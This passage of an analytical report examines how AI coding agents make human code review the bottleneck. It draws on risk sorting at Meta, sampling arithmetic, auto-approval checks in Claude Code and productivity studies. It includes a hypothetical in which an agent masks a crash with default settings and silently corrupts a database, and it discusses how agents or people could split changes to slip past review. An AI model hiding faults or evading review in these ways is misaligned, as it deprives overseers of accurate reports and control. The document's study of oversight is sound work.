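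Zechner also explains why the faults would compound. Before an agent changes a program, it has to search for existing code it could reuse, and the larger the program, the more it misses. When it misses a function, it writes another version, which makes the program larger and the next search less reliable. Each agent also works from only part of the program, with little information about the others' decisions. Zechner thinks two people using agents can create as much complexity in weeks as large companies build up in years.

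A change can also look sensible in one file and do harm elsewhere. *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a program that can't read its settings file. A crash would expose the problem at once, but an agent may add default settings so that the program keeps running. Two hours later, someone discovers that the program has been writing incorrect records to a database.

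Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal. He cites recent outages, buggy products and stories he has heard from other companies. Researchers could test several of his claims: that agents miss more existing code as a program grows, that they repeat errors a person would learn to avoid, and that the programs they write become harder to change.

Supporters of agents can reply that agents also repair code faster than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer writes 200 lines a day with one small fault per 100 lines, and later finds half of the faults. One fault a day remains. Agents writing 20,000 lines a day with the same fault rate introduce 200 faults. If other agents find and fix 95% of them, ten a day remain. The agents' code has a tenth as many faults per line, but the program gains faults ten times faster. If the team needed the extra code, the agents have done better work, but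 if most of it consists of features nobody asked for, the team has taken on ten new faults a day for little benefit.

Repairs can also introduce faults. If every five repairs cause one new fault, clearing 100 faults takes 125 repairs. If every ten repairs cause nine, it takes 1,000. If each repair causes one new fault on average, the work never ends. An agent that misses half the copies of a function when fixing a bug could approach that rate.

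The Bun rewrite supports the reply because it removed far more bugs than it is known to have introduced, although it had thorough existing tests and close supervision. But tests tend to miss the clutter that worries Zechner, such as the duplicate function in Effect that the maintainer had to point out. Philipp's agent repeated the same logic across several versions of an encryption scheme, and the proofs still passed.

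Some clutter is easy to prevent automatically. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro use rules that require every function to have a unique name and all database queries to go through one interface, which makes an agent's search more likely to find the right code. They also find that agents do better on libraries, which usually solve one defined problem, than on products, where billing, permissions and the user interface affect each other. Zechner's argument is probably weakest for small, well-separated programs, and he exempts many of them. He is happy to give agents tasks that don't require understanding the whole system, work they can evaluate themselves, and tools that nobody's income depends on, as long as a person makes the final check.

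### Why Ronacher thinks review can't be handed over

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, compares software to the British textile industry in *The Final Bottleneck*, published in February 2026. Faster weaving caused a shortage of yarn, and faster spinning then increased the mills' need for cotton. Agents have similarly moved the bottleneck in software to review by making code quicker to write than to check.

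Ronacher expects machines to speed up review, but he thinks this will leave people with an awkward job. By the time a change reaches a person, the best available machine will already have reviewed it. But a machine can't be accountable for the result. If a person must be accountable, Ronacher argues, that person needs to understand what the machine produced, and people can only understand so much in a day. He imagines agents turning customers' complaints into changes overnight, other agents reviewing them, and people rubber-stamping the results in the morning.

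More people can now produce code. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro note that marketing staff can submit changes and that chief executives who used to be engineers have started programming again. The engineering team still has to keep the software running, and the number of people who can take responsibility for it hasn't grown to match.

In *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (2026), a developer describes a feature that had seemed simple but came to 50,000 lines. It appeared to work, but reading it at 500 lines an hour would take 100 hours. The developer would have shipped it unread in a side project, but thought the risk of an outage was too great in a system with real users. The maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland says that because his name is on the code he ships, he is responsible for any security hole in it, whoever wrote it.

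Teams can test the claim that writing has become faster than review by measuring their queues. The claim that a machine can't be accountable is a legal and moral judgement, which better models won't settle. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an accountable person must understand the code. Managers routinely answer for work they haven't read. A person could instead accept responsibility for the results, test the software thoroughly and pay for the damage if it fails. StrongDM's software factory works without anyone reading the code, and Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger as saying that he doesn't read most of the code he ships. Even the developer with the 50,000 lines often skips code that only controls how a page looks, provided it looks right and works.

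Catalini and colleagues also separate understanding a system from verifying what it produces. A chemist can use an AI's prediction of a protein's shape without knowing how the AI made it, as long as an experiment can confirm the shape. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell work with a promise to cover the losses if it goes wrong. Ronacher considers a similar arrangement from the textile mills, where responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. He thinks responsibility for software could move up in the same way, though he doesn't yet see how. Despite his title, he doesn't think review is the final bottleneck, because society will insist on some way of holding people responsible.

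Replacing faulty goods works for cloth because the buyer can see the flaw and a new piece fixes the problem, but nothing can be replaced to undo a leak of medical records. Accountability for results therefore has the same limit as the software factory, because someone still needs a way to find irreversible faults before release. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) treats this as a decision for institutions, which can either keep human judgement as a deliberate safeguard or build chains of AI checkers and bring people in only for uncertain or serious cases.

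### Limiting what comes in

If review can't speed up, a project can accept less work. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from all but trusted contributors and sometimes pauses contributions altogether. OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests open when Ronacher wrote. A long queue delays work and can also waste it, because the program keeps changing while a pull request waits. After a while nobody can merge the pull request without redoing it, and its author may have lost interest.

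Zechner similarly recommends that teams let agents write only as much code each day as people can review. Two people who each review for two hours at 500 lines an hour can review 2,000 lines, a tenth of what he says agents can produce in a few hours. He would also write the overall design by hand, because the effort gives people time to decide whether they want a feature at all.

Catalini and colleagues would set the limit by how much leakage a firm can tolerate. In the earlier illustration, a firm that accepts 60 pieces of leaked work could let agents do 1,000 pieces if 40% of the work is verifiable, and 3,000 if 80% is. A limit set this way gives the firm a reason to invest in better checking, which a fixed daily limit doesn't.

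Another option is to make contributors help with the reviewing. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 1,565 papers for review in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. Gan found that reviews grew even faster than papers, rising from about three per paper to nearly four. Since 2025 ICLR has required every paper to have an author who signs up to review. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale between 2019 and 2026, with most of that drop coming by 2023. Neither change shows that the reviews got worse. ICLR's growth shows that review capacity can increase twelvefold or more when enough qualified people submit work and the organisers can call on them. A small software project is less able to do this, because a stranger who submits a fix may not know the program well enough to judge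 other people's fixes.

Limits based on trust also have drawbacks. They block a stranger's good fixes along with the bad ones, and they make it harder for newcomers to earn trust by contributing. They don't stop a trusted contributor from running twenty agents either, and one person's agents were enough to flood Effect.

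## The case for reviewing less output, chosen by risk

Osmani, who runs popular open-source projects, would rather read some contributions less closely than limit them. He wants people to focus their attention where an error would do the most damage. He wouldn't leave all the checking to agents, because they can share blind spots.

Some large teams already work this way. The Claude Code team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more incidents or *reverts* (merged changes that are later undone), according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. Meta merges hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes through an automated process. Willison also argues that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change".

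### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

chance of an error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss if it is missed > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $40, 5% of changes contain an error and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. Each check then has a 3.5% chance of preventing a loss, so it is worth doing if an error would cost more than $40/0.035, or about $1,143. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 35%, the threshold doubles to about $2,286. The table shows the same calculation for four invented changes.

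| Change | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss if missed | Average loss avoided | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | 10% | 90% | $50 | $4.50 | No |
| Layout of an internal report | 5% | 70% | $500 | $17.50 | No |
| Discount calculation | 5% | 70% | $5,000 | $175 | Yes |
| Login rules | 2% | 40% | $200,000 | $1,600 | Yes |

Checking the login change is worth the most, even though that change is the least likely to be wrong and the hardest to review. Which checks are worth most can change when reviewers are short of time. If a proper check of the login rules costs $500 in expert time, the same money would pay for 12 checks of discount-sized changes, which would avoid $2,100 in losses.

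A team can estimate the first two numbers from its own records but usually has to guess the loss, so the rule is better at separating a $500 problem from a $200,000 one than at deciding close cases. It also leaves out what people learn by reading each other's work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. Osmani would therefore also consider how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it.

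### Sorting by risk

Osmani recommends that reviewers "tier by risk, not by author". A change to a configuration file gets an automatic style check and a glance. A change to the payment system gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person who owns that system. For his own projects, he asks agents to sort incoming pull requests by whether they look safe, need work or are dangerous. He spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones, gives most of his time to the dangerous ones, and makes the decision to merge himself.

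Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give the most detailed account of risk sorting in practice. Over a year, the average size of a change at Meta doubled and each developer submitted 51% more of them, while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Meta's answer, a system called RADAR, works roughly like this for changes written by AI:

1. It identifies which automated tool or set of instructions produced the change and looks up that source's record.
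2. It sends some kinds of change straight to a person, including any that touch open-source code or code covered by financial reporting law.
3. A machine learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default only the safest 20% go on, or the safest 50% if the source has a good record.
4. A language model reads the change. It must put every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
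5. If the change passes everything, RADAR merges it after a delay in which a person can still object. If it fails at any stage, it goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR takes the author into account, contrary to Osmani's slogan. A set of agent instructions qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents for 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted them. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. Considering a source's record makes sense under the break-even rule, because the record is evidence about the chance of an error and is available before anyone reads the change.

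RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This shows that Meta can identify a large group of safe changes in advance, but not that skipping human review is harmless, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. An ambiguously worded footnote suggests that human reviewers would not have caught the incidents that occurred.

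The ranking model still misses many harmful changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes finds 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes contain 30 of them and the other 9,000 contain 20. A team that reads every flagged change and catches 70% of the harmful ones prevents 21 incidents, compared with three or four if it read 1,000 changes chosen at random. Ranking makes the same reading time about six times as useful, but 29 incidents still get through.

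### Reading a random sample

Sorting depends on a prediction about each item, whereas random sampling doesn't. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, includes it among the jobs that people should keep when agents do the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for StrongDM's test runs. If a fraction p of the output is wrong, the number of items n that someone must read to be 95% sure of including at least one error is

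n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

| Share of items that are wrong | Items to read | Working days at ten reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

The formula doesn't include total volume, because the chance that a randomly chosen item is wrong depends only on the share of errors. Volume matters only when the sample is a large part of the batch. If 1% of the items are wrong, a reviewer must read 258 items from a batch of 1,000 and 298 from a batch of 100,000, and 299 is enough for a batch of any size. Between those two batches, the share that people read falls from about a quarter to 0.3%, so sampling can keep up with agents that work a hundred times faster.

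A sample measures how well the agents are working, but it leaves most of the errors in place. If 1,000 of 100,000 items contain errors, reading a sample of 299 would find about three of them. The team then has to find the cause, correct the instructions and recheck the batch. A clean sample is also weak evidence about next month's output if the team has since switched to a new model.

Sampling fails to catch rare disasters in time. If one agent action in 100,000 deletes a customer's records, a reviewer would have to examine almost 300,000 actions to be 95% sure of seeing one such deletion. By then the agents would probably have deleted several customers' records, because the reviewer sees only a fraction of what they do.

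Sampling also fails for errors that the reviewer can't recognise. The p in the formula should be the share of items containing an error that the reviewer would notice. If 1% of items are wrong and the reviewer notices 70% of errors, the sample grows from 299 to 427. If the reviewer notices only 10%, it grows to 2,995. A reviewer who notices none will report a clean sample however many items they read. To test for this, *Flow-by-Flow* recommends regularly planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

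### Approving the plan and the limits

People can also do their checking before the work starts. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone and submits about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, and 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours at a time. An automated gate checks the code before it merges, and Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck. He has largely stopped reading the code, but he still works out what each change is for. Osmani doubts the method would suit a team with many users and an old system whose code has undocumented hazards.

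Many people already decide what a coding agent should do and let it work out most of the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten agent actions, so approving one plan can replace about ten approvals.

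People also seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests to take an action. Most of those requests are for routine commands, so even careful reviewers would approve them more often than plans. But the 39% rejection rate suggests that people don't approve plans out of habit, as they do when they have approval fatigue.

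Besides a plan for what the agent should do, the team needs limits for when the plan is wrong. For example, Claude Code's automated check is meant never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends extending an agent's authority to one class of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. Under that scheme, editing documentation well for a year would not qualify an agent to delete records. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani (2026) says he still reads code but is deliberate about where he relies on such limits to check it.

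Advance approval can fully replace reading when the plan determines the result. For example, Meta uses some programs that rewrite code by fixed rules, such as replacing an outdated function wherever it appears. Once reviewers approve such a program, its individual changes need no review. When a language model does the rewriting, the result can differ each time, so RADAR checks every change. A written plan for an agent is more like the language model case. If the agent makes 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, a reviewer who approved the plan has seen few of the choices that could go wrong.

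### Watching with the power to interrupt

The person can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

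Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. If so, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic argues that regulators therefore shouldn't require approval of every action and should ask whether people can intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

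The data fit other explanations too. Claude Code required approvals unless the user changed the settings, so some experienced users may just have learned how to turn them off. The study included only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user, whose tasks may have been harder and needed more correction. Interruptions aren't always oversight, either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study can't show how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

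Its figures on reversibility support choosing by risk more directly. Of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). A person who approved only those would review one action in 125. However, Claude classified each action on its own, and a series of reversible actions can still do lasting harm if nobody notices in time.

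People were also less involved in complex work, playing some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks aren't always risky, but a team that chose what to review by risk would at least want to know why people were less involved in them. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

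Automatic approval has since become normal. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. An automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar check, reports that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

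Watching works only if the person can react before the damage is done. In Anthropic's February data, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to understand a command and stop it. RADAR's delay before merging gives people a fixed period in which to object. The same delay would help with payments or emails, though it slows the work somewhat.

### When the sorting rule is wrong

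Choosing by risk means estimating the risk before anyone has read the item. File names, the size of the change and the author's record help, but a single line in a configuration file can turn off the login check for every customer. In Osmani's example, configuration changes get a glance because most are harmless. A model that reads each change could detect the exception. The Claude Code team uses a model to set how much human approval a change needs, which may be none. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every reviewer in the team's process is Claude, so the model that judges the risk may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

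A sorting rule that sends people too few changes is also hard to detect. Reviewers complain about the workload if they get too many, but if they get too few, the queue looks shorter and the team finds out only when a dangerous change that nobody read causes visible trouble. The Claude Code team uses reverts and incidents to spot problems. According to paddo, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share reverted fell by over 40%. That is encouraging, but people revert only the faults they notice. The number of reverts can also rise while the share falls. Doubling the volume and cutting the share by 40% would produce 20% more reverts.

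Random sampling from the low-risk group is the natural way to look for hidden faults. If the rule is so wrong that 5% of the supposedly safe changes are faulty, 59 reviews will probably turn up at least one fault. Sampling takes much longer when the rule is fairly good, because there are fewer faults to find. In the example based on Meta's ranking model, 20 of the 9,000 unflagged changes cause incidents, and a reviewer who never misses a fault would need to read well over 1,000 changes to be 95% sure of finding one of the 20.

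People and agents can also learn to avoid review. If small changes go through unread, a contributor can split a large one into 20 pieces that each look harmless. RADAR makes this harder by limiting each set of instructions to between 10 and 2,000 merged changes a day.

The small faults that worry Zechner are a harder problem, because none of them is worth a $40 check. If 5% of changes add a useless function that will cost $200 to clean up, reviewing 2,000 changes would cost $80,000 and save at most $20,000, so the team should skip the reviews and clean up later. But if each useless function makes the next one more likely, as Zechner argues, the loss from each is higher than $200 and grows with every change the team leaves unread. The team would then have to judge the condition of the whole program from time to time, because the break-even rule applies to only one change at a time.

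### Limiting what enters review

Sorting reduces the number of items that people read, but the high-risk group still grows as output grows. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates how much time a one-off reduction buys. If the review load grows by a fraction g each year, review capacity stays the same and a reduction leaves a share r of the load, it delays overload by

ln(1/r)/ln(1 + g) years

If a team filters out 90% of the work and reads the rest, its reading load will take almost nine years to return to its original level if the volume of work grows by 30% a year, and a little over three years if the volume doubles every year.

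*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting what enters review at institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. The proposed limit doesn't depend on the quality of a submission, because an AI judge could make mistakes and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to protect.

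A computer counts features of each submission, such as pages, claims and references. It divides each count by the median for past submissions, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results. A patent application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references scores 8. One with ten times the median number of pages but very few claims and references scores 10, because low counts don't offset high ones.

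Submissions with ordinary scores go straight into the queue, up to an allowance for each person. For anyone who wants to submit more, or something longer, a verified person has to spend time separately for each submission, so that nobody can clear a thousand at once. The requirement is time rather than money because a fee that deterred rich companies would shut out everyone else. It must not depend on a judgement of the content or take up reviewers' time.

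*Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of waiting at an office that checks identity documents. With a base time of two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. The paper uses this example only to prove that the four requirements are compatible and doesn't recommend it, partly because waiting would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

The institution also limits the hours reviewers work, for example to 100 a week. If the score underestimates how long a submission will take, reviewers finish fewer that week and the rest wait. This avoids the unnoticed failures of risk sorting, because submissions that nobody has read stay visibly in the queue. The drawback is that good submissions also have to wait.

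People would learn to tailor their submissions to the score. When the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. *Flow-by-Flow* accounts for this in a simulation with assumed growth rates, since nobody has tried the design. In the simulation, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers, from year five to year eight. If applicants learn to beat the score within about six years, the design does no better than adding reviewers in most runs. The limit on submissions has the more lasting effect because it slows growth, while the score only lowers the starting point.

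The score measures how much work a submission makes for reviewers, not how much harm it could do. That is acceptable in a patent office, where examiners review everything in the queue. A company that lets low-scoring changes skip review would also need to estimate harm, because a one-line change to the login rules would get the lowest possible score.

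## What happened to finished work when writing code became faster

Limiting what enters a queue helps only if the queue delays the work. If planning, testing or a shortage of customers limits output instead, faster review would increase it very little. Several studies published in 2026 are relevant because they compare how much code people write with how much work they finish.

### More code, a few more releases

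*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It measured what happened after developers started using each of three kinds of AI tool. *Autocomplete* suggests code as the developer types. A *synchronous agent* writes and edits code while the developer watches and approves. An *asynchronous agent* works on a task alone and then submits a pull request.

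The study pairs each adopter with someone who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. It uses developers from a year earlier because a developer in 2025 who showed no sign of using AI may have been using it privately. It requires a pull request because people tend to try new tools when they are starting a busy spell. For each pair, the study compares output in the 11 weeks before adoption with output 21 to 30 weeks after it.

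The table shows the average increase per developer. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a version of a program packaged for people to use. The figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.

| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
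| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues round the cumulative increase in commits to 40%, 140% and 180%, and compare the 180% with a 30% increase in releases. But the release figure excludes asynchronous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

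These are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Synchronous agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active, so the total amount of code grew by less than the averages. Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with AI, because people may adopt tools at busy times. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to people who took up Docker, a packaging tool, commits stayed 23% higher. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the error from this timing.

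The release figure is less certain than the others. It covers only people who had released something in the weeks before they adopted agents, about 12% of adopters. It also varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for OpenAI's Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose each tool. And a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a project that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year if each version has twice as many improvements.

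Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, and faster code review wouldn't fix either problem.

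### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages, in which lines of code become files, then commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as review or design decisions. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one of these inputs can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra code can't make up for a shortage of review, just as a car factory with spare bodies but no spare engines can't build more cars. Above 1, a team with plenty of code could largely make up for the shortage. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close enough to zero that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of review.

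Suppose the previous stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort as before. The next stage then produces

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

times as much. Here σ is the elasticity and θ, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the stage depends on what it receives rather than on the effort put in. At σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to A^θ. The table assumes that θ is 0.5.

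| Growth in what the stage receives | Growth in what it produces, σ = 0.25 | Growth in what it produces, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 3.16 times |
| unlimited | 1.26 times | unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code gives 21% more output, and a further fivefold increase adds only about five percentage points. After that, more code adds almost no output unless people spend more effort on the next stage or get better at it. Amdahl's law gives a similar limit for a single job.

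The estimate comes from how quickly the gains shrink between stages rather than from observing code review. It is evidence that something after the writing stage holds releases back, but that could be testing or coordination as well as review. The calculation also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although a team with a long queue can move people from writing to reviewing. Agents also tend to write longer code than people do, which may account for some of the drop from 741% more lines to 109% more commits, though this matters less for the gap between commits and releases.

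The study's adopters started using their tools by December 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A better model could widen the gap by writing more code, or narrow it by writing code that needs less correction. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to ease the later bottlenecks as it improves.

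### Longer waits for approval at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures review itself, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The data include pull requests, reviews, calendars and tickets from the task tracker Jira. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November version of the paper covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

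Firms adopted coding agents at different times. Chen and Stratton compare how each adopter changed with how other firms changed over the same period. They argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long it spends on security checks, legal approval and trials, which should have little to do with how fast it was growing. But if well-run firms get through those steps sooner, some of the benefits attributed to agents would actually come from good management.

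Woodruff gives these results for firms that adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Length of the review once started | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
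| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

A Jira issue is a ticket for one piece of work, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. Resolved issues therefore measure finished work better than pull requests, which may never be merged. "Borderline" means chance could plausibly explain the increase.

This is the best evidence so far that review limits output. Firms moved a lot of labour into review, but code still waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and approvals slowed down. If firms had run out of things to build, they would have had no reason to move that labour, and the wait wouldn't have grown.

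Woodruff concludes that reviewers are reading more carefully, and the extra comments support him, but most of the additional time to approval was probably spent waiting, first for a reviewer and then for the author to answer comments. Review labour and lines of code both rose by about 44%, so people spent roughly as much effort per line as before. They spent only about 6% more per pull request (1.434/1.357). These are rough ratios of averages across firms, but they are consistent with a queue close to capacity, where a little extra work causes a long delay.

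Hiring more reviewers may not shorten that queue quickly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so new reviewers would first have to learn it. AI reviewers haven't removed the bottleneck either. Although 79.1% of the firms use them, people still do most of the reviewing and write most of the comments.

Chen and Stratton's August 2026 version, which covered 718 firms up to March, found smaller effects. Agents raised pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%, but there was no significant rise in resolved issues or in *epics* (whole features or projects). It ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, slightly less than the 13.7% in the November version. Agents may have started to affect finished work as the models improved or as firms learned to use them, though the set of firms also changed between the versions. The August version found no sign that teams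 were resolving bigger issues rather than more of them.

Woodruff changed his mind because the number of bug reports stayed flat. Two days earlier, he had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it without reading much of it, and that what they ship breaks more often. Neither is evident at these firms. He points out that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a bug report is very different from an outage. The study has no data on outages, but one engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed blamed AI-written changes for some outages at the engineer's company. That company now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

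Chen and Stratton also project software output to 2031. If review stays at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. The 341.4% figure holds only if coding keeps getting faster for five years and nothing else limits output once review speeds up. The app store data cast doubt on the second condition, at least for consumer software.

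Woodruff expects executives to see the difference between those projections and demand quicker approvals. Approvals can get faster because smaller changes and better tests help reviewers understand the code sooner, or because reviewers have stopped reading it. A firm that tracks only approval time might not learn which has happened until something breaks months later.

### Other reasons why finished work lags behind

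Some extra pull requests may contain useful work that no ticket records. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This work included small tools, extra documentation and repairs to things that had annoyed people for years. Suppose a firm used to submit 100 pull requests a month, one for each ticket, and now submits 136 and resolves 114 tickets. If the other 22 were minor repairs without tickets, they would explain the whole gap between pull requests and tickets, and no finished work would be missing. Reviewers would still have to check them, so everything else would wait longer.

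Jellyfish, discussing an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, suggests that engineers may spend the saved time testing more thoroughly or tidying up old code. Managers may also keep AI on low-risk jobs, such as fixing old bugs, where even large time savings add few new features. These explanations could all be true alongside a review bottleneck, and it would be hard to tell from ticket counts how much each contributes.

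In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, and argue that AI mainly speeds up the doing. On this view, a firm that fixed its review queue would soon be waiting for decisions about what to build. Chen and Stratton's results don't contradict this, because a firm can only discover its next bottleneck after relieving the current one.

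The answer also depends on what counts as finished. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. Engineers can get closer to such a target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, so the count may rise faster than the amount of useful software.

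### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied its own staff, who use agents more heavily than people at most companies. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The study combines employment records, usage logs, calendars and measures of output with 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account from 华尔街见闻.

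Output rose in several departments. Salespeople closed more sales each, and the company processed more contracts per person. Both measures are closer to finished work than lines of code are. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts commits per engineer in 2026 at 5.1 times their December 2025 level. It also reports that 192 engineers who adopted agents added much more code than 74 who didn't, and that agents' changes were undone no more often than people's. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so those who expected to benefit most may have adopted them first.

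Anthropic reported in December 2025 that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering department adopted Claude Code. That is much smaller than the later rise in commits, but the two figures can't be compared directly because both the models and the staff had changed by then.

The study concludes that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

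| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

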